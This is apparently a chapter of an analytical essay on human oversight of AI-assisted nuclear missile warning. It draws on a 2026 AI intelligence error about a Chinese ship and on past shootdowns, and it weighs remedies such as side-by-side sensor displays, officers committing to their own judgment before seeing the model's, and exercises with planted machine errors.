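A 2026 case involving an intelligence report, not missile warning, shows how far a machine's mistake can spread once it looks like ordinary staff work. That spring, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

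An analyst at Special Operations Command had queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. Schuler (2026) recounts in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the manifest information came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

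Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. They discovered the chatbot's error and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

The account comes from four anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately comment.

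The chatbot's first answer contained the error, but the second use of AI probably did more to spread it. According to Schuler, the familiar format apparently made the analysis look conventional. Readers had no obvious sign that the central claim came from one chatbot's reading of a manifest. Planners worked on how to intercept the ship, and no one revisited what was on board until the operation was about to begin. This resembles the second version of the imagined conference, except that these officials had enough time to prepare a boarding party before anyone checked.

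The comparison is loose in other respects. A general chatbot interpreting documents is a different tool from a model that classifies satellite tracks. The missile-warning network has one certification process, whereas CNN found no single standard in the military for verifying AI-generated information. Better governance might have stopped the ship report earlier. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reports that Democratic senators have sought an investigation of AI errors in military operations because they are concerned that the Pentagon has put adoption ahead of governance.

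A false report of this kind could still reach a nuclear conference indirectly, through the intelligence that commanders use to judge the prior odds of an attack. If an AI-written report wrongly stated that a submarine crew had received orders to fire, every later hot spot near that submarine would look more threatening, even if the warning model was working perfectly.

### Two kinds of mistaken shootdown

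During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, an American F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. In the Tornado's case, the software classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. A crew that believes such a missile is coming has a strong reason to fire quickly and very little time to consider whether it is an aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn also blame established practice, which defaulted towards the automated settings and so made it normal to accept the system's output.

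The opposite happened in July 1988, when the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's own inquiry supports a slightly weaker claim, that the recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but no display on the ship simply read "airliner". Members of the crew reported a descending Iranian F-14 fighter.

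One crew member had briefly picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft, and associated it with the airliner. The inquiry concluded that people under great stress then distorted the later data to fit the scenario they expected. Much as in the Tornado case, an early label shaped how the crew interpreted later information, but here the label came from a person.

The *Vincennes* case is strong evidence that keeping machines out of the assessment would not prevent framing. It also suggests that showing officers the sensor data may not be enough, because the correct altitude was available on the ship and people misread it. If the crew had received a clear automatic assessment that the aircraft was climbing and probably civilian, 290 people might have lived.

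### Whether officers would only be ratifying

Critics of using AI in nuclear warning fear that officers would approve its conclusions without testing them. Defenders can answer that software and summaries have framed these conferences for decades. According to Marsh, the system labelled an event as a threat or no threat before the officers conferred, and the NMCC may have received only NORAD's summary. A president in 1985 might therefore already have been approving a conclusion that nobody at the Pentagon could check.

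This answer is right about the past, but machine learning would extend the framing to judgments the older software left to people, such as whether the attack is real and what the enemy intends. It could also combine these judgments in one number. That number would be harder to question than a commander giving an assessment by voice, whom others can interrupt and ask what he has seen.

Others doubt that officers would trust a machine so readily. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure probably exaggerates the distrust, because the trial totals appear to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant who was already right and had nothing to change. The 702 members of the public each did five easier rounds, and about four ninths of all rounds came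 with AI advice, so roughly 1,560 of the easier rounds would have included it. The reported total is close to that, at 1,592. For the cadets, the expected number is 524 and the reported total is 516.

Some people do distrust AI. In the nine-country survey, those who knew least about it followed it less than those who knew a little. But distrust doesn't cancel out automation bias, because the same command could disbelieve a true warning one year and endorse a false one the next.

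The best argument for a machine assessment is that people panic, and an accurate assessment might calm them. In November 1979, a model with access to all the sensors could have reported within seconds that neither the satellites nor the radars supported the mass raid on NORAD's screens. In June 1980, a displayed probability near zero might have given Strategic Air Command a reason to stand its crews down much sooner. Anchoring on such an assessment would have helped. The aircraft survey offers some support for this argument. Among participants who had done badly during practice, accuracy in using an algorithm's advice rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

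A low score also frames the conference. If a real attack looked unlike anything in the training data, the system might score it at 2 percent, which would discourage the questions that could expose it. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, expect current AI to amplify people's blind spots in a nuclear crisis and to overwhelm leaders with information. A short headline is the obvious remedy for the overload, but it is also the format that prompts the fewest questions.

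A model is also more likely to calm people when the fault is in the computers, as in 1979 and 1980, than when a sensor has detected something real but misleading, as in 1983. In the second case, the model may just attach a precise-looking probability to the mistake.

Officers should usually agree with a good model, so frequent agreement would not prove that they were simply approving its output. Better evidence comes from cases in which the model is wrong and someone could have noticed. The cadets rejected wrong advice more than 90 percent of the time when they could check the answer themselves, which suggests that trained people do not automatically accept a machine's advice. In the thesis experiment, about two thirds of those with the reliable AI also declined to launch.

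A machine assessment might change little when a missile comes from a nearby submarine, because officers would hardly have time to test a human assessment either. With a land-based missile, they have several minutes while they wait for the radars. That is enough time to ask where the second track is, as long as the screen still shows that it is missing.

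## Whether staff could question the machine in the minutes available

Officers can correct a wrong assessment only if someone notices a reason to doubt it, can reach evidence that the model did not produce, and has time to test the doubt against that evidence. Someone on the call must also have the authority to change what participants hear. In November 1979 officers corrected a wrong assessment in under six minutes. In June 1980 they had their doubts and their evidence within minutes but took half an hour to end the alarm.

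Suppose, for illustration, that each condition holds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. All four would then hold 41 percent of the time. A display that made every error obvious would raise this only to 51 percent, because officers would still need the evidence, the time and the authority.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, propose a similar test for any military AI that advises people. Decision-makers must be able to judge whether its findings are true, form an informed view of its advice, foresee the effects of acting on it and filter out what they reject. Most of their argument is about time, although they don't list it as a separate requirement.

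### Twelve minutes, less everything else

The timeline below is for a submarine-launched missile that arrives in 12 minutes. It assumes that crews must carry out any launch order before impact. The times for detection, labelling, radar, assessment and launch follow the 1985 timetable given earlier. The other times are assumptions, and a minute to get the president on the line is optimistic.

| Minutes | Officers wait for radar, which reports early | Officers act on satellite data alone |
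|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 12 | 12 |
| Detection and first report | −2 | −2 |
| Labelling the event a threat | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Convening the duty officers | During the radar wait | −0.5 |
| Waiting for radar | −3 | None |
| Commander's assessment | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reaching the president | −1 | −1 |
| Briefing the president | −1 | −1 |
| Sending and carrying out the order | −3 | −3 |
| **Left for questions and a decision** | **1** | **3.5** |

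If the radar needs seven minutes instead of three, the middle column ends three minutes short. The time to carry out an order is also uncertain. NTI gives two minutes for land-based missiles, but a 1975 RAND study posted by the National Security Archive (2019) estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. With seven minutes in that row, both columns fall below zero.

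Suppose telephoning a sensor site and getting an answer takes 90 seconds. If an officer calls after the president has been briefed, the call takes longer than the time remaining in the middle column and uses over 40 percent of the time remaining in the last one. Calling as soon as the satellite report arrives causes no delay, because everyone is waiting for the radar anyway. Even the shortest radar wait leaves time for two calls, and several officers could call different sites at once.

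Nearly all the practical chances to question a machine therefore come before the commander gives an assessment. With a submarine missile, an objection first raised in front of the president is probably too late. The wait for radar also has to be kept. Skipping it would give the president two and a half more minutes, but it would remove the period in which staff can run checks without adding delay. A model that reported 99 percent from satellite data alone would make skipping the wait tempting.

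Officers also need to know whether a sensor that reported nothing was working. Hayes quotes a 2011 rule that theatre-warning crews must report an outage immediately if it lasts, or is expected to last, more than two minutes. Two minutes is a sixth of this missile's flight time. Strategic-warning crews may follow a stricter rule.

For a land-based missile, estimates of the president's decision time vary widely. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports analysts' estimates of less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. An NTI timeline allows two or three minutes at best, while the 1985 timetable allowed 17 to 21. The estimates seem to differ mainly in how much time they set aside for assessing the attack, briefing the president and launching. Whichever estimate is right, the staff's best opportunity to check the machine's assessment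 is the three to seven minutes spent waiting for radar.

### Who gets the minute that a model saves

Faster labelling and assessment might save about a minute, but Amoroso and colleagues doubt that leaders would gain anything from it. Even if a model is usually right, staff cannot tell from its record whether today's report is one of its rare mistakes. Models can also make errors that no person would make, and are often too opaque for anyone to find the reason quickly. Someone therefore has to verify any report of an attack, which may use up the time saved. If a model saves one minute and the check takes 90 seconds, leaders have 30 seconds less to decide.

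That is true if the check is new and starts only after the model has finished. But officers already call sensor sites while they wait for radar, and a model might help by showing them which site to call first. The argument is stronger against software that combines all the sensor readings into one result, because officers would first have to work out which readings had produced it.

The saved minute could also go to whoever acts next. Amoroso and colleagues describe reports by the magazines +972 and Local Call, based on anonymous sources, about AI systems that Israel's military used to select bombing targets in Gaza. The systems reportedly raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, and another said staff felt judged by the number of targets they produced. Israel's military has disputed parts of this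 account. If the account is accurate, all the time the software saved went into producing more targets rather than reviewing them more carefully.

The comparison is loose because warning crews have no quota of attacks to find. But a headquarters that received assessments a minute earlier could easily start launching aircraft and briefing the president a minute earlier too. Commanders could prevent this by setting the earliest moment at which an assessment can become final.

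Machine learning could also make warning more reliable instead of faster. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, studied the problem for the Pentagon after Congress asked for a report. They drew on 33 interviews, a workshop and two table-top exercises. They concluded that in a large attack, even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes to decision time, because the missiles' flight time sets the limit. They suggested giving priority to reducing false alarms, partly by continuing to rely on several independent sources.

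### Showing the evidence beside the conclusion

The simplest remedy is to show what each sensor has found next to the model's conclusion, so that a missing radar track stays visible.

Pentagon planners have had a chance to build this into a presidential decision-support display. According to Chambers and colleagues, they approved the display's main requirements in early 2018, and the Air Force was leading its development. Until then, a president in the most urgent cases would probably have received the assessment by voice or video, without visual aids like the hurricane models used in other emergencies. Chambers and colleagues wanted the display to be detailed enough for a complicated attack but simple enough to guide a choice. Showing one line for each sensor would be a reasonable compromise.

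Written explanations are a less promising remedy. In experiments published by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in 2021, people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with AI advice. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when they made checking it much easier than solving the maze unaided. The written reasoning in the 2025 interface study described earlier made little difference.

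These results are consistent with each other if an explanation helps mainly by making an error quick to find. A message such as "Radar: one track, two expected" does that in a second or two, while a paragraph about why the model gives 99 percent confidence does not, and may simply persuade people that the model is right. None of the tasks closely resembled missile warning, so the direction of these effects is a better guide than their size.

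Showing sensor data side by side is useful only if the readings are independent, and they are not if software has lowered the radar's threshold where a satellite reported a launch. The radar could instead report what it finds at its normal threshold before using a lower one in the area the satellite indicated. This would take a few more seconds and add some clutter. During a real attack, it would also make the sensors appear to disagree more often, because the radar could miss a faint warhead at its normal threshold.

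Officers also need a way to get the evidence without going through the model. Under the 2011 instruction, if data lines or the computers at Cheyenne Mountain fail, sensor crews read their data aloud to the Missile Warning Center in a fixed format, a procedure called "voice tell". Commanders could also let officers use it when they doubt the computers. If voice tell took 90 seconds, it would fit into the wait for radar.

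### Answering before the machine does

Another remedy is for officers to record their own judgment before they see the model's. In the earlier example, five officers' estimates of the chance of an attack ranged from 10 to 70 percent, then converged after they saw the model's estimate of 90 percent. If they wrote their numbers down first, the commander would know that three of them had thought an attack no more than 30 percent likely.

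Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this kind of design in 2021 with 199 people choosing ingredients to make meals healthier. One version made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did. But people liked the most effective designs least, and the benefits were greatest for those who enjoy hard thinking.

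In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, even when it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Officers in a conference who had already committed to "no attack" could likewise defend that answer when the machine correctly reported an attack.

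More recent results are mixed. In 2025 Selin Everett and colleagues reported a trial in which 70 clinicians diagnosed cases about equally well whether they saw an AI's analysis before or after forming their own. This suggests that people lose little accuracy by forming their own view first, but it doesn't show that doing so protects them when the AI is wrong. The 2025 interface study, on diabetes management decisions, found that people reflected more when the AI asked them questions but often performed worse.

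This remedy has limits. In the aircraft-identification experiments described earlier, all participants answered before they received advice, yet some still followed the AI when it was wrong.

Hiding the software's results until officers record their own judgment would add little delay. The software DIU wants to buy would display its results within five seconds, so if officers took 30 seconds to record a judgment, the results would have to stay hidden for about 25 seconds. That is well within the wait for radar, and bomber crews could start their engines on the model's report in the meantime. DIU's list of requirements does not include hiding the results from anyone.

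### A second model, an appointed doubter and planted errors

Higgins suggests running several algorithms trained on different data, so that one bad dataset does not affect them all. This works to the extent that the models make different mistakes, but programs written separately often make the same ones.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed this in 1986. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. In a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because some inputs were hard for everyone. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

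Suppose a model raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 harmless events. If a second model has the same false alarm rate and its errors are independent of the first's, both would raise a false alarm in only one harmless event in a million. If the second model instead repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both would raise a false alarm in one event in 2,000, only half as often as the first model alone.

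Requiring both models to agree would also mean missing more real attacks. If each model independently detects 95 percent of attacks, both will detect the same attack only about 90 percent of the time. It would be better for staff to check the sensor data when the models disagree than to let the models vote. For submarine-launched missiles, the second model would not help even in this way if interpreting it required several minutes or a different team.

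An officer could also have the job of arguing against the assessment. This would give one person permission to doubt in front of senior people, and it would take perhaps 30 seconds. But appointed doubters are less effective than real ones. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found in 2001 that people produced more original thoughts after hearing someone who truly disagreed than after hearing someone playing devil's advocate. An officer who objected to every alarm would also soon be easy to ignore.

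A better job for this officer would be to answer a few fixed questions. Which sensors should be detecting this missile but are not? Did data from one sensor determine where another searched? Could sunlight or a known rocket explain the signal? Someone may already do part of this work. The 2011 instruction mentions "walkers", and Hayes thinks they are probably watch officers who move between consoles, collecting reports and sorting out discrepancies. If so, a walker would see a mismatch before the conference heard the finished assessment.

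It is unclear how well such questions would fit the conferences. Chambers and colleagues reported in 2019 that the scripts had become "more conversational and less interrogative" to suit the way presidents normally talk with advisers. That probably helps a president who has never taken part before, but it would be a loss if the questions that disappeared were about the evidence.

Some of the most direct evidence supports exercises with planted machine errors. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

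Planted errors would also let commanders test whether their crews can challenge the machine. The test needs a fairly large number of errors, because a crew that catches all 30 in a set could still have a true miss rate as high as 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The exercises should also include surprising but correct warnings, or crews may learn to reject anything odd.

Senior officials are harder to train this way. Chambers and colleagues expected them to have little time and to worry that news of a poor performance might leak. They also warned that an official who attends only one exercise may rely on it too much in a real crisis, and might disbelieve a true warning if that exercise featured a machine error. The exercises also have to stay off the live system, because simulated data caused the false alarm of November 1979.

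### Who answers for overruling the machine

Formally, the NORAD commander answers for the assessment, whether he accepts the machine's conclusion or rejects it. The people below him face the lopsided blame described earlier. Amoroso and colleagues also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who point out that an official who goes along with a system can blame it if it proves wrong.

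Commanders could reduce this pressure by allowing "unresolved" as an answer alongside yes and no. An officer could then take a doubtful headline off the screen without declaring that no missiles were coming. If the attack proved real, he would only have delayed the headline. But everyone might choose "unresolved" because it is the safe answer, so the label should expire after, say, 90 seconds, when the commander would have to decide.

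Rank creates another difficulty, because the people who know the data best are usually junior and may not be on the call. Meanwhile, Chambers and colleagues found that most people likely to take part in a president's deliberations had had minimal exposure to the process. Amoroso and colleagues expect subordinates to copy superiors who readily accept machine advice. One simple protection is to ask the most junior person first, as British courts martial do when they vote, because a captain would find it much harder to voice doubt after a four-star general has said that the attack looks real.

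Amoroso and colleagues want commanders to define who is responsible for the system's design and deployment as well as its use. Otherwise, a crew could be blamed for missing an error that the certifiers should have caught. If a state launched nuclear weapons because it honestly but wrongly believed it was under attack, it is legally unsettled whether the mistake would excuse the launch.

### Whether staff would still know how

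People who seldom do a task without a machine may become worse at it. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this among experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found growths in about 28 percent of patients before its introduction and in about 22 percent in the few months after. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

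Automated filtering could make warning crews worse at spotting signals that only look like missiles, a skill they need to challenge the machine effectively. A filter that removes 80 percent of false tracks also removes 80 percent of a crew's practice in recognising them. If the filter works as intended, the crew would still see all the ordinary real launches, so it could stay good at confirming missiles.

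Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that a loss of skill could lead to panic if the AI failed. Chambers and colleagues describe an earlier loss of skill, unrelated to AI. During the Cold War, watch teams across the US government followed the routine behaviour of Soviet nuclear forces every day, so they had a good idea of what was unusual, but this practice has since withered.

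Higgins wants early warning to keep working without AI in case the AI fails. Crews would need regular shifts with the filter off to make that realistic. On those shifts they would face about five times as many tracks, so they would have less time for each and might make more mistakes. Running the unfiltered shift at a backup site, while the main site kept its filter, would avoid most of that risk but require more people.

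### Delay, and forces that can wait

More checking can delay a true warning. Chambers and colleagues count this as miscalculation, along with acting on a false alarm, because a president who lacks confidence in an assessment may fail to act when action would have helped. In the timeline for a submarine attack, one badly timed check leaves no time for a decision. An enemy that knew American officers would pause over any mismatch between sensors might also try to create one.

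Officers can avoid some of the delay by immediately starting reversible steps, such as sending up aircraft, and checking the assessment while crews move.

More fundamentally, forces that can survive an attack remove much of the need to decide so quickly. Submarines on patrol could still retaliate after the silos were destroyed. Chambers and colleagues note that each American silo missile now carries one warhead, so losing one matters less than it once would have. They expected "scant pressure" to launch if an enemy attacked only a few silos. The pressure would be high, they thought, only if a massive strike seemed likely to succeed, which they considered extremely unlikely.

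Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky (2022), in *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, similarly expect leaders to deliberate more when they have more time, and to place great value on forces that can survive a first strike. A president who has resolved to wait does not have to decide on retaliation before the missile arrives, so officers can keep checking the warning until the predicted time of impact, when they will learn whether it was real.

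A president who waits in Washington may not survive the attack, and may fear that, even if they survive, they will lose contact with the forces. Surviving forces therefore help only if a successor and the communications network survive too. Even if the president waits, someone must decide within minutes whether to move leaders and fire interceptors.

Chambers and colleagues recommend keeping the ability to launch quickly because an enemy planning to destroy the silos then can't be sure the missiles will still be there. They also agree with a 2010 Pentagon review that taking missiles off alert could tempt an enemy to strike before the missiles were ready again. The Congressional Research Service describes critics who want to reconsider the option of launching quickly because its time pressure could start a nuclear war by accident.

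The deterrence argument requires an enemy to believe that a quick launch is possible. A president could keep that option but refuse to use it while officers were still disputing the assessment, which would lose little deterrence and give the staff time to do their checks. Chambers and colleagues themselves report that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning.

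### What the proposals and the purchase documents ask for

The published proposals cover different parts of an effective challenge.

| Source | What it asks for | Conditions it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Chambers and colleagues, 2019 | Exercises for senior advisers, reliable conference links, forces and communications that survive an attack | Time |
| Federation of American Scientists, 2025 | Guidelines and metrics for proposed uses of AI, training in critical thinking under stress | Noticing |
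| Higgins, 2025 | Independent sources, several models, warning that works without AI | Evidence |
| Amoroso and colleagues, 2026 | Interfaces suited to human limits, assigned responsibility, training in scepticism | Noticing, authority |
| DIU, 2026 | Confidence scores, transparent reasoning, data provenance, years of stored data | Noticing, evidence |

Only DIU's list specifies what a supplier should build. It also requires documentation that lets the government evaluate the models and their test data, which would help certifiers find errors before a crisis. But a product could meet the provenance requirement with a record that takes an analyst ten minutes to read, which is too long to be useful during an attack by a submarine-launched missile.

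The other documents give advice. Amoroso and colleagues want systems to slow people down before high-stakes judgments. That would be sensible for choosing bombing targets, but in a 12-minute warning it works only if the pause happens while staff are waiting for radar data. The federation's workshop participants knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for deciding where AI belongs in nuclear command. They also thought much of the existing system was too old to support AI immediately, so officials still had time to develop both.

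None of these recommendations sets a testable number, such as how quickly an officer must be able to open the readings behind an alert or how many planted errors a crew must catch. They also don't specify who may remove the machine's headline from the screen. A purchase requirement could be as specific as DIU's five-second limit for displaying a result. For example, it could require that an officer be able to open the sensor readings behind any alert within ten seconds, and that the model's conclusion stay hidden until the staff have recorded their own.
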